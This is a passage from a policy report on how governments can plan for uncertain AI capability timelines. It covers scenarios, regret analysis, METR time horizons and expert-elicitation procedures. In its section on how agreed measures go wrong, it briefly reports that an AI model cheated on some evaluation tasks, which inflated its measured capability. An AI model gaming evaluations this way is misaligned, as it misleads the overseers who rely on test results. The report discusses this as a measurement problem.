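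The set's most useful feature is that two of its trajectories contain two scenarios each. Even if an employment ministry knew for certain how capable AI would be in 2030, it would not know whether to prepare for a boom in new jobs or for mass redundancy.

The office excluded likelihoods from the work, arguing that more data and calculation cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty. That goes too far, since many forecasters give probabilities for outcomes like these and revise them when evidence comes in. A better reason is that forecasters disagree so much that any official probability would start the argument the scenarios were meant to avoid. The office also left out British government action, so that departments can add their own policies and see what changes. CBO holds the law fixed for much the same reason.

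The scenarios leave out some possible futures. The office acknowledges that it generally assumed more capable AI would be more widely adopted, although law, culture or restricted access could keep adoption low. A cybersecurity agency might worry about a future in which criminals use very capable AI while hospitals and banks are still waiting for approval to defend themselves with it.

The scenarios also cover a narrower range than the forecasts do. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. Lifland and colleagues give roughly even odds that something very similar will arrive before 2028, so a plan can pass all five tests without being tested against that possibility. At the slow end, progress in Slow Burn falls off only after 2028, and AI writes nearly all code by 2030. A department that wanted to test its plans against AI progress stopping next year would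 have to write that scenario itself.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, took a similar approach in a February 2026 paper. It described four trajectories for AI and found too little evidence to rule out any of them. That does not make the four equally likely, because an outcome can be unlikely without being ruled out.

### Planning without a forecast

Scenarios are of little use unless planners apply them, for example by testing a plan against them. In robust decision making, a method that researchers at RAND developed in the early 2000s, planners start with a plan and look for the futures in which it fails, instead of predicting the future and then choosing the best plan for it, as they normally do.

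The earlier example of a reserve of grid controllers shows how this works, using invented costs. Training the reserve takes six years and costs £60 million. Keeping it ready costs £10 million a year. Each year in which AI runs the grid with no reserve costs £100 million in expected blackout damage. Costs after 2045 are left out.

Planners begin with two candidate plans, training from 2027 or from 2039, and cost each one for AI arriving in 2028, 2033 and 2045. They then calculate each plan's regret, which is how much more it costs in a given future than the cheapest plan for that future. Next they look for the arrival date at which the better plan does worst. For training from 2027, that date is 2028, because the country would go five years without a reserve. They add a version of this plan that keeps retired controllers on call until 2033, at £5 million a year, which halves the damage in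 the meantime. They then repeat the test with all three plans.

| Plan | AI arrives 2028 | AI arrives 2033 | AI arrives 2045 | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Train from 2027 | £680m | £180m | £180m | £220m |
| Train from 2039 | £1,760m | £1,260m | £60m | £1,300m |
| Train from 2027, with retired controllers on call | £460m | £210m | £210m | £150m |

Ministers can identify the amended plan as the one with the smallest maximum regret without estimating when the AI will arrive. They need probabilities only to work out what they would have to believe to choose differently. Compared with the amended plan, training from 2039 saves £150 million if the AI arrives in 2045 and costs an extra £1,050 million if it arrives in 2033. Even leaving 2028 aside, training from 2039 is the better choice only if 2045 is more than seven times as likely as 2033. Experts who disagree about the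 date might well agree that nobody can be that confident in 2045 over 2033.

Planners should vary the other assumptions too. If a year without a reserve cost only £10 million, training from 2039 would cost no more than training from 2027 in any of the three futures. The choice depends heavily on the cost of blackouts, and engineers know far more about blackouts than anyone knows about when AI capabilities will arrive. A real analysis would use a computer model to test each plan against hundreds or thousands of combinations of these assumptions.

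A weakness of this method is that omitting a future has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. If the planners had never considered 2028, the largest regret would be £120 million for the original plan and £150 million for the amended one, so they would have chosen the original plan, without the retired controllers. Because of this weakness, it matters that the fastest British scenario starts in 2029.

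In a related method, adaptive pathways, planners put measures in sequence and tie each later one to a signpost, an observable event that triggers it. The government might put retired controllers on call now and start building the back-up rooms once a grid company somewhere runs a control room overnight with no staff. This works only if the signpost appears early enough to complete the measure before it is needed. Three years' warning would be enough to build the rooms but not to train controllers, so the government has to decide about training without waiting for a signpost.

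*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) pilots a third approach, which defence and disaster planners have used for decades. Planners work out what a government would have to be able to do in a wide range of emergencies, then which of those abilities it needs most. The pilot covered four kinds of AI threat: loss of control over AI, dangerous concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each kind, the researchers chose three yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone intended the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit each combination of answers. Where several fitted, they favoured the more severe. This produced 28 scenarios.

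They also listed 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as cutting off AI systems already in use. For each capability in each scenario, a rater decides whether it would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. The rater then scores its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales.

Decision rules turn the ratings into priorities. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability counts in a scenario if it is relevant, at least partly effective and free of severe side effects, and its score is the share of scenarios in which it counts. Other rules count only capabilities with no substitute, or only those with low side effects. Most rules gave a similar ranking, with mobilising government institutions and joint international action near the top. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities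 able to change the course of a crisis, under which containing deployed AI systems came first with 32% of scenarios and mobilisation counted in only 4%.

If the rankings are that stable, a government could start preparing before it had agreed on how much risk to accept, let alone on a date. But the evidence is thin. Four of the paper's five co-authors did the rating, and they rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Mengesha and colleagues say they consider the specific ranking tentative.

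Another problem is that the rules agree with each other partly because they all require a capability to be at least partly effective, and more raters would not fix that. The one rule that set a higher bar for effectiveness produced a different order. A government that cares mainly about stopping a catastrophe, rather than managing one smoothly, would have different priorities and would still have to argue about them.

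The pilot also found, perhaps more usefully, that the raters thought a government could improvise only one of the 13 capabilities. In the loss-of-control scenarios, up to 12 were indispensable at once, so having most of them might be worth little more than having none, as with the three parts of the grid fallback.

All these methods favour low-regret measures, which are worth taking in almost any future because they help in many and cost little in the rest. Mengesha and colleagues suggest two: naming in advance which institution would lead in each kind of crisis, and checking that officials have working contacts with AI companies, their suppliers and regulators in allied countries. Both are cheap enough to justify even in Slow Burn, where the researchers' comparison suggests that few of their crises could happen. But a government might take the cheap steps, announce that it is prepared, and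 never get to the expensive ones, such as training controllers.

### Can each department pick the future it likes?

Scenarios without probabilities seem to encourage departments to choose whichever one suits them. A finance ministry could plan for the boom in the Augmented Growth scenario while an employment ministry planned for the small job losses in Slow Burn. Departments would still be preparing for different futures, but they could all cite the same official document to justify their plans.

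The usual reply is that departments can't choose a scenario, because a plan has to pass in all of them. An employment ministry that likes Slow Burn must still show what it would do in Transformation Economy. The Government Office for Science intends departments to use the scenarios this way, but it has offered them only help and encouragement, and the document is explicitly not a statement of policy. The reply works only if someone outside the department checks the tests and the department has to define a pass before it sees the results. For the grid, a pass might mean restoring manual control within a day.

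Even with good enforcement, some plans cannot pass in every scenario at an acceptable cost. No retraining programme is the right size for both Slow Burn and Transformation Economy. The ministry can build a small programme that can expand quickly, which will often be the best answer, or ministers can accept that the plan fails in one scenario and put their reasons in writing. Ministers who accept the failure are judging that scenario unlikely enough to neglect, and it is better to say so than to pretend they have no view on probabilities.

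Counting scenarios does not avoid the judgement either. Two of the five British scenarios have slow progress and only one has a take-off, so a plan that works in four of the five may fail in the only one that matters. Mengesha and colleagues make the same point about their own library: if planners give the scenarios no weights, the choice of scenarios sets the weights instead. Their example is an American list of emergency capabilities, which leaned towards terrorism because 12 of the 15 scenarios behind it were about terrorism.

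So the reply holds for testing plans but not for dividing up money. A finance ministry with one budget and six departments cannot fund a plan for every scenario, so it needs either a single figure or a set of weights. A government will want both a single figure and scenarios, and it should check that they are consistent. The OBR's growth forecast looks most like Slow Burn, where AI gives the economy little lift. If a British department wins money for a plan built around Transformation Economy, the Treasury will be funding a plan for one scenario from revenues forecast under something closer to another. That may be sensible insurance, but officials should be aware of the mismatch.

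| Type of decision | Best served by | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National budget | A figure, with a range beside it | Revenue and spending have to add up |
| Size of a building, stockpile or training intake | A figure, after tests against scenarios | Builders and trainers need one specification |
| Start date for a slow preparation | A figure | Waiting uses up time that no one can buy back |
| Contingency fund | A range | The same money can cover several outcomes |
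| Programme that can grow or shrink | A range | Managers need to know the smallest and largest likely demand |
| New law or long-term strategy | A scenario set | It has to work in quite different worlds |
| Who leads in a crisis | A scenario set | The kind of crisis matters more than its date |

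## Choosing what the figure measures

A department that needs a single figure has to decide what the figure measures. The year AGI arrives is a poor choice, even though most published forecasts are about it. One reason is that a change of wording moved one survey's median by 69 years.

The main problem with using the AGI date for every purpose is that a government would prepare too late for most of them. The LEAP panel's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so it is met only when AI can do the hardest one. Running a grid control room is one of these occupations, and AI will be able to do it by the time AGI arrives, quite possibly years earlier.

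### Four tests

A useful planning quantity passes four tests:

- People who disagreed about the forecast can agree afterwards on whether the thing has happened.
- A named decision depends on it, so that a different date would lead somebody to act differently.
- It could plausibly arrive within that decision's lead time. If controllers take six years to train, ministers have nothing to decide today about a capability that nobody expects for 20.
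- Its definition states which policies the forecasters should assume.

The 2027 date from Lifland and colleagues assumes no deliberate slowdown, so a minister who is considering one needs a second forecast that includes it. For this reason, Sarma and colleagues recommend asking forecasters conditional questions, such as how a date would change under different investment or diplomatic choices. Hidden assumptions can also make a figure circular. If forecasters expect people to keep control of the grid because they expect a law requiring it, officials can't use their date to decide whether to pass the law.

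The year AGI arrives does badly on these tests, because the LEAP panel would have to vote on whether it had arrived and no particular decision depends on the answer. The table compares the alternatives, assuming a lead time of six years.

| Candidate | Can outsiders observe it? | Decision it suits | Likely to change within six years? | Main policy to state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time horizon | Yes, for public models | When to review plans | Yes | Limits on AI development |
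| Share of AI research done by AI | Only with companies' help | Oversight of AI companies | Yes | Limits on AI development |
| Cyber or biology evaluations | Yes, if government runs them | Defences against misuse | Yes | Who may use the best models |
| Cost per task | Partly | Retraining and staffing | Yes | Taxes and liability rules |
| OECD indicators | Yes, with some judgement | Long-term strategy | Probably, but in coarse steps | Limits on AI development |

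The share of AI research done by AI depends on what is counted. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) gives OpenAI's figure of 3.1 working days of effort by AI agents for every eight hours of human labour, which puts AI's share of the effort at about three-quarters (3.1 parts in 4.1). But the researchers who trained GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched that September, credited all of its central ideas to people, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports a third measure, an estimate that AI could account for about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Outsiders also depend on what companies release, and Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks.

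Cyber and biology evaluations are closer to real decisions. A health ministry could link tighter screening of synthetic DNA orders to the first AI system that passes a particular biology test. But a higher score does not always mean more danger, because defenders may have the same AI. Sarma and colleagues suggest asking whether a capability changes the existing balance, such as that between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity.

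Cost matters most to an employment ministry, since a firm has little reason to replace staff with AI that costs more. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes one way to measure it. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which people and AI achieve the same improvement, and below it AI is cheaper. METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which each 1% gain in speed took about $2,500 of human labour. Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000, and their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. METR considers the human cost very uncertain, and a contest for programmers is weak evidence of the cost of an accountant.

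The OECD's indicators cover the widest range. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, score AI from 1 to 5 on nine abilities: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, critical thinking, memory and learning, vision, physical manipulation and robotic intelligence. Separate scores let them describe futures that a single number would hide, such as AI advancing only in digital work. But the levels are too coarse for setting a schedule, and the starting scores describe AI in late 2024. Averaging the nine scores would also be a mistake, because the step from 2 to 3 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that every measure of AI capability has this defect, unlike a thermometer, whose degrees are all the same size.

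### The time horizon, worked through

The time horizon has the longest record of these measures. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced it, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks and averages the times of those who succeed to get each task's length. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, six times each. METR fits a curve to the results that shows how the chance of success changes with task length, and the 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. Task length is used as a measure of difficulty, and the AI usually finishes much faster than a person would.

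Even on these tasks, an AI's success rate can differ greatly between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that an AI can do half of every two-hour task, or that it will succeed in half its attempts at each one.

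To project the horizon, a planner multiplies the starting value by two for each doubling:

Future horizon = starting horizon × 2^(months elapsed ÷ months per doubling)

In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. If time horizons double every seven months, they will double 8.3 times by December 2030, 58 months later, and reach about 3,700 hours, or roughly two working years of 2,000 hours each. If they double every four months, they will double 14.5 times and reach about 280,000 hours, or roughly 140 working years.

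The starting point has since moved. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a week is counted as 40 hours and the starting date is the model's launch in September, 51 months remain.

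| Starting point | Months per doubling | Doublings by December 2030 | Horizon in hours | Working years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 hours, February 2026 | 7 | 8.3 | 3,700 | 2 |
| 12 hours, February 2026 | 4 | 14.5 | 280,000 | 140 |
| 40 hours, September 2026 | 7 | 7.3 | 6,200 | 3 |
| 40 hours, September 2026 | 4 | 12.8 | 280,000 | 140 |
| 40 hours, September 2026 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 740,000 | 370 |

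The four-month projection hardly changes, because growth from 12 to 40 hours in seven months is almost exactly a four-month doubling. This supports the faster trend less strongly than it appears to, because the February figure has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*) and METR made the later measurement on a different set of tasks.

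In its own data, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. Changing only where the trend line starts can move the projection from two working years to 140.

The disagreement looks much smaller if planners fix a capability level and forecast when it will be reached. From 40 hours, the horizon has to double 5.6 times to reach one working year. If it doubles every seven months, it gets there around the end of 2029, and if it doubles every four months, in the summer of 2028. Those dates are only about 17 months apart, whereas the same two assumptions give horizons for December 2030 that differ 44-fold. Departments schedule preparations by date, so they should define the capability first and ask forecasters when it will arrive.

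### Why it does not measure messy work

Neither 3,700 hours nor 280,000 hours is a forecast of what AI will be able to do in an ordinary workplace. Nobody has timed a person on a 280,000-hour task, and no one person could finish one, because it would take 140 working years. METR warned that, on the tasks it used until this autumn, measurements were already unreliable above 16 hours.

The tasks are also much tidier than most jobs. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists differences that METR acknowledges: a computer can score every task, no task involves other agents, and few involve penalties for mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that goals in real workplaces can change during a project, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether it went well. Witkin concludes that the measure is almost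 uninformative. That seems too strong, because a model with a longer horizon is usually better at programming, but the criticism is a fair warning to anyone planning for hospitals or control rooms.

METR's November update included a few tasks that call for judgement. Faisal reports that in one of them, AI models designed evaluations for METR to use in its own research. METR's staff judged none of the evaluations good enough, but the best model came close to the standard, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

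Data from inside AI companies gives a rough idea of the gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two hours, about a twentieth of METR's figure. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

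In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares horizons on real work with projections from benchmarks, both at 80% success. He puts the horizon on real work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's data for unclear tasks and faulty tools. The benchmark projections were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR estimates task length by timing contractors who are new to a project, and they can take far longer than regular staff.

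Naam finds that the gap has been growing, in which case planners cannot correct for it with a fixed delay. If real work always lagged 33-fold behind, they could allow for five doublings, or 20 months at the four-month pace. Naam's evidence covers only a few months at one company, and OpenAI's researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so it is too early to say how fast the gap is growing.

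### How an agreed quantity goes wrong

A benchmark saturates when AI solves nearly all its tasks and further improvement no longer shows in the score. A department watching a saturated test could easily conclude that progress had stopped. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, so a plan for 2033 could outlast three of them. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's earlier set took people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. It is safer to agree on which ability to measure and let the testers replace the tasks.

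However, replacing the tasks can unintentionally change what the figure measures. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. METR published both sets of results, so readers could see what had happened, but a department with a trigger at 180 minutes would have had to act because of a change in the test.

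Scoring rules can matter even more. In June, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on some tasks. Metavert gives the model's time horizon as about 11 hours if METR counts cheating as failure, 71 if it excludes those attempts, and more than 270 if it counts cheating as success. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. By contrast, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

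Officials can also confuse the date when AI can do a job with the date when organisations start using it for that job. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, in the newsletter fasterplease, argued that a record on METR's tasks would not by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. If AI can run the grid in 2033 but the grid company waits until 2038 to use it, a reserve of controllers ready in 2033 sits idle for five years, which costs £50 million on the invented costs used earlier. Ministers may be willing to accept that cost, but they need both dates to know about it.

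### A model definition

The energy department cannot use any of the general measures to predict when AI will be able to run a control room. A horizon at 50% success is especially unsuitable, since a system that mishandled half of all grid emergencies would be useless. METR does not report horizons at 99% because it would need many more tasks. The definition below therefore uses 300 simulated emergencies. A system that failed 1% of the time would handle all 300 correctly only about once in 20 attempts (0.99^300 is about 0.05), so handling them all is good evidence of a lower failure rate, if the simulated emergencies resemble real ones.

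1. The planning figure is the first calendar year in which an AI system passes the unattended grid control test.
2. To pass, the system runs a detailed simulation of the national grid through 300 emergencies without human help. In every one, it keeps power on for at least as many customers as a licensed team of controllers did in the same emergency. Any attempt to interfere with the simulation or its scoring counts as a failure.
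3. The energy regulator draws the emergencies at random from a secret collection. It tests the leading systems every six months, including unreleased ones where companies allow it.
4. The system costs no more to run than the control-room staff it could replace. It does not have to be on sale.
5. Forecasters assume that current laws on AI and electricity stay in force and that no government deliberately slows AI development. They give a second date for any slowdown that ministers are considering.
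6. Ministers use the figure to decide when to start training reserve controllers (six years), drafting the emergency law (three years) and building back-up control rooms (two years). A department that wants to use it for anything else first explains in writing why it fits.
7. The figure does not cover adoption. The energy department publishes a separate forecast of when the grid company will first run a control room without staff.
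8. When the regulator changes the emergencies, it retests the best earlier system on the old and new collections and publishes both results. If it changes the standard for passing, it gives the test a new name, and departments keep the old figure until forecasters have dated the new one.

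## Who assembles the evidence, and by what procedure

Once the energy department has defined its grid control test, somebody has to find out when experts think an AI system will pass it. If a minister just asked a few well-known people in the industry, their date might be right, but nobody else could check where it came from, and any department that disliked it would have a good excuse for ignoring it.

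### A date in a speech

European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen recalled in Brussels in May 2025 that when officials negotiated the current budget, they thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she added (von der Leyen, 2025, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*).

She named no source for either date and did not define human reasoning. She was arguing for a more flexible budget, because 90% of the current one had a fixed purpose from the start. For that, she only needed to show that expectations about AI can change a lot within one budget period.

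In November the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) published an open letter in which 73 scientists asked her to withdraw the statement, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). A Czech blog post, *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), reproduces part of the letter. The signatories wrote that the evidence the Commission disclosed, after a lengthy process, consisted of marketing statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, by two of the signatories, Shrishak and Birhane (2025), reports that the letter had more than 200 signatures a week later.

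A Commission spokesperson replied that it was only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested, not predicting human-level AI for the following year. RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* quotes the spokesperson telling reporters that responsible planning means "preparing for different scenarios". People who hear a year in a speech will reasonably take it as a forecast, even though "approach" is weaker than "reach".

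The scientists were right about the evidence, because three executives who all profit from enthusiasm about AI are closer to one source than to three. Their claim that the statement was inaccurate was weaker. By 2026 AI systems were solving important open problems in mathematics, which many people would count as approaching human reasoning. Others would not, and von der Leyen never defined the phrase, so the disagreement can't be settled.

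### Two studies of the same earthquakes

At the end of the 1980s, American nuclear regulators had two careful syntheses of expert opinion that disagreed. Both were probabilistic seismic hazard analyses, which estimate how likely the ground at a site is to shake harder than a given level within a given period. Large earthquakes are rare in the eastern United States, so seismologists have few measurements, and well-informed experts interpret the same measurements differently.

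*Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) describes two studies of earthquake hazard at nuclear plants. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the regulator, covered the 69 sites east of the Rocky Mountains that had working plants. Its staff questioned experts individually, with separate sessions on where earthquakes start and how strongly they shake the ground, and then combined the answers. The Electric Power Research Institute, the power industry's research body, covered most of the same sites. It put its geoscientists into teams and questioned each team as a unit. Its own analysts estimated the shaking using a weighted combination of models.

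At most eastern sites, the two studies' mean estimates of the hazard differed significantly, while their medians were much closer. This can happen when a few experts hold extreme views. Suppose four experts put the yearly chance of dangerous shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The median is 1 in 100,000, but the mean is about 1 in 4,800, roughly 21 times higher, because of the fifth expert's estimate.

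Several comparisons over the following years failed to explain the whole difference. In 1993 the regulator, the Department of Energy and the industry institute set up the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). Some of those involved wanted it to resolve the dispute, but the committee decided it would be more useful to develop a better procedure for future studies, which it published in 1997.

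Its main conclusion was that such studies differ mostly because of how people run them, and less because of the science. A later summary, *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998), lists the faults in earlier work. Responsibility for the combined result was too diffuse, and experts spent too little time face to face. Sponsors fixed the method of combining answers before anyone had seen them. Experts were often unsure whether they were there to defend their own theory or to judge everyone's.

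### Advocates and evaluators

SSHAC's remedy was to separate three roles. A proponent argues for a particular model. An evaluator weighs all the models, including any of their own. An integrator works out how opinion is distributed across the field. The same person can take different roles at different stages, as long as everyone knows which role that person is in.

In the most elaborate version, a team of typically two or three people runs the study and takes responsibility for the result. The team can invite proponents to present their models and debate them with a panel of evaluators. Each evaluator then gives a personal probability distribution and, now acting as an integrator, estimates the distribution that the whole informed scientific community would give. "Informed" means having the right training and detailed knowledge of the specific question. The team uses these answers to build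 the final distribution, which it has to document and defend.

People can easily confuse an expert's own forecast with the expert's view of what others think. The first LEAP report misreported its 23% figure because of this kind of confusion.

SSHAC did not try to make the experts agree about earthquakes. Budnitz and colleagues distinguish four things that people can mean by consensus:

- every expert believes in the same number or model
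- every expert gives the same probability distribution
- all the experts accept one combined distribution as a fair picture of their panel
- all the experts accept one combined distribution as a fair picture of the wider scientific community

The committee aimed for the last of these, which it thought might be the easiest to reach. An engineer who expects AI to pass the grid control test in 2028 and an economist who expects it in 2045 may never persuade each other, but both could accept that, say, a quarter of informed people expect it before 2030. A government can plan on that figure without either of them pretending to have changed their mind.

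This also helps with eccentric views. In one earlier study, an expert was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity would strike throughout the north-eastern United States. Equal weights on a panel of five would give that view a fifth of the total. If the whole panel, including that expert, agrees that only one specialist in a hundred would share it, the team can instead give it a weight of one in a hundred.

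The method is harder to apply to AI because people disagree about who belongs to the informed community. A team that counted the researchers in the 2023 survey would get a central estimate in the 2040s, while one that counted the heads of AI companies would probably get one before 2030. A rare view can also be correct. In 2022, only a small minority thought AI would probably reach the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, as it did.

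SSHAC's definition of an outlier gives dissenting experts some protection, because it applies only if they also cannot support their view with solid data or reasoning. However, the other experts decide what counts as solid.

The National Academies' review, *Summary and Conclusions*, praised SSHAC's contributions to the practice of hazard analysis. It is hard to test whether the procedure makes estimates more accurate, because the earthquakes in question are so rare. The committee had the more modest goal of producing results that would stay stable for five to ten years unless significant new information appeared. An AI panel should not expect even that much stability, given that the AI Futures Project changed its dates three times in 2026.

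### From invitation to second forecast

A full SSHAC study can be very expensive, and the committee thought most technical questions did not need a panel. It defined four levels of effort, the lowest being a literature review. For the grid, a panel might be worth the money only for the date that determines when to train controllers.

Two cheaper procedures also ask people more than once. In the Delphi method, experts answer a questionnaire separately, usually without knowing who gave which answer. A coordinator then sends everyone the group's answers and reasons, and they answer again, sometimes over several rounds. IDEA, a variant of Delphi, stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Participants make a first estimate alone, see each other's answers, discuss them and make a second estimate, and the organisers average the results.

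Anderson-Samways and Delaney used IDEA in a three-hour online workshop in 2025, described in *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, to forecast whether the American government would run the project that produces the first AI able to speed up AI research tenfold. They preferred IDEA because they understood Delphi to require a consensus probability, which would give a false sense of certainty. Not every Delphi study requires one, but the concern is reasonable.

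A government that wanted a forecast of this kind would appoint an owner, choose experts and have them declare their interests. It would then fix the questions, ask each expert for a private forecast, have the experts discuss the forecasts, ask again, and write up the result for review. The owner should have no stake in the answer. In the grid example, that rules out the energy department, because an early date would help its bid for back-up control rooms. The government's chief scientific adviser would be a better choice.

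Anderson-Samways and Delaney listed 82 candidate participants and scored them on knowledge of the American government, knowledge of AI and forecasting record. They invited 26, and 11 accepted: six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. They had aimed for six to 12 participants because larger groups are only slightly more accurate.

This produced a good mix of expertise, but a planning baseline also needs a spread of opinion. Eleven people with different jobs might all expect AGI by 2035. Before sending the invitations, the owner could ask each candidate roughly when they expect AGI.

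Conflicts of interest are harder to deal with. In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), the ICCL urged the Commission to keep anyone with a conflict of interest off the scientific panel the EU was setting up under its AI Act. Six weeks later, in its *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024), it praised the Commission for draft rules that made the absence of conflicts a selection criterion. The president's speech, with its evidence from three chief executives, came about six months later.

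Excluding company staff would lose valuable evidence, since few other people have seen unreleased models. Under SSHAC's roles, company staff could present their evidence as proponents, and people with less at stake could evaluate it. Reputational interests are worth declaring as well as financial ones, since someone who has become well known for predicting a particular year also has something to lose.

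The questions need testing before anyone answers them. Anderson-Samways and Delaney put theirs through several rounds of comment. In the final version of one question, participants imagined that the AI system appears in the United States by the end of 2035, then gave the probability that the government both decides when to start and stop developing it and acquires the finished model. Despite this testing, several participants overlooked the condition in a separate question about military control, so their first answers were invalid.

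The workshop began with training in forecasting. Each participant then privately entered a forecast and the reasons for it in an app. Private answers keep a group from following whoever speaks first or has the highest rank. The organisers next revealed all the forecasts under pseudonyms and handed out data on 35 past American innovations, sorted into five overlapping groups.

| Group of past innovations | Share led by the government |
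| --- | --- |
| Megaprojects | 78% |
| Ambitious science and engineering projects | 63% |
| Technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% |
| Earlier AI systems | 23% |

The organisers' calculator gave a 59% chance of a government-led project when each group had equal weight. Eight of the 11 participants raised their forecasts because of the data. Participants who had seen only the figure for earlier AI systems might have kept their forecasts lower, so whoever prepares the briefing pack has considerable influence. A government could reduce this influence by letting proponents of different views each add evidence to the pack.

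After a discussion, the average final forecast was 34%, with policy experts averaging 40% and forecasters 28%. Each participant also gave a 90% interval for the answer an ideally rational and fully informed forecaster would give. The average interval ran from 11% to 61%, which reflects how unsure participants were of their own forecasts rather than how much they disagreed with each other.

The discussion did little to bring people's forecasts closer together. First forecasts accounted for 90% of the variation in final ones (an R² of 0.9), and the average interval became slightly wider, from 48.9 to 50.1 percentage points. Anderson-Samways and Delaney also report that the changes were fairly small on average, which the R² alone would not show, because it would not have fallen if everyone had moved up by ten points.

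The workshop also produced reasons that a planner can use, so an owner should not count this as a failure. For example, four participants thought the AI system might arrive within several years, too soon for a slow-moving government to have built it. If forecasters came to expect a later arrival, those four would have reason to raise their estimates of the likelihood of a government-led project.

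There is less evidence that these procedures produce accurate long-range forecasts. IDEA is too new to have a long record, and Anderson-Samways and Delaney found only two studies of Delphi's accuracy over periods of years to decades. They also cite a rather different Metaculus forecast, which gave a 13% chance that a government project would develop "transformative AI". The two questions are not the same, but a minister who saw only one answer would get a very different impression from a minister who saw only the other.

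The last step is the write-up and its review. For difficult questions, Budnitz and colleagues strongly recommend reviewers who follow the work as it happens. A reviewer who arrives at the end can do little about a badly chosen panel. Anderson-Samways and Delaney published every participant's forecasts and their analysis code, but withheld names unless people agreed to be identified. Outsiders can therefore check the average without learning who held an unpopular view. A plain average is only one of several ways to combine such forecasts.

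### Three bodies that already exist

A government might prefer to rely on an official body that already assembles evidence about AI. Three of the most prominent differ in who appoints the members, who controls the text and what the members must agree on.

The first *International AI Safety Report* grew out of a request by the countries at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the latest edition, describes an advisory panel to which 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative. More than 100 experts contributed, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and they jointly had full discretion over the content. This keeps governments from rewriting the findings, but it does not by itself determine how many experts must accept a claim before it is included.

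The General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the UN's scientific panel in February 2026 for three years. They serve as individuals and promise not to take instructions from any government. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes its content as a "broad consensus" and explains that no member has to endorse every point. The members also affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning it was not unanimous. Three people at the United Nations University helped edit and draft the report, and answered to the panel on matters of substance.

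The panel produced its report within three months of its first meeting, and requiring unanimity would probably have delayed the report or weakened its findings. But readers cannot tell from "broad consensus" which findings some members rejected. An energy department would want to know whether the doubts concerned the pace of AI progress or something unrelated to its plans, such as children's toys.

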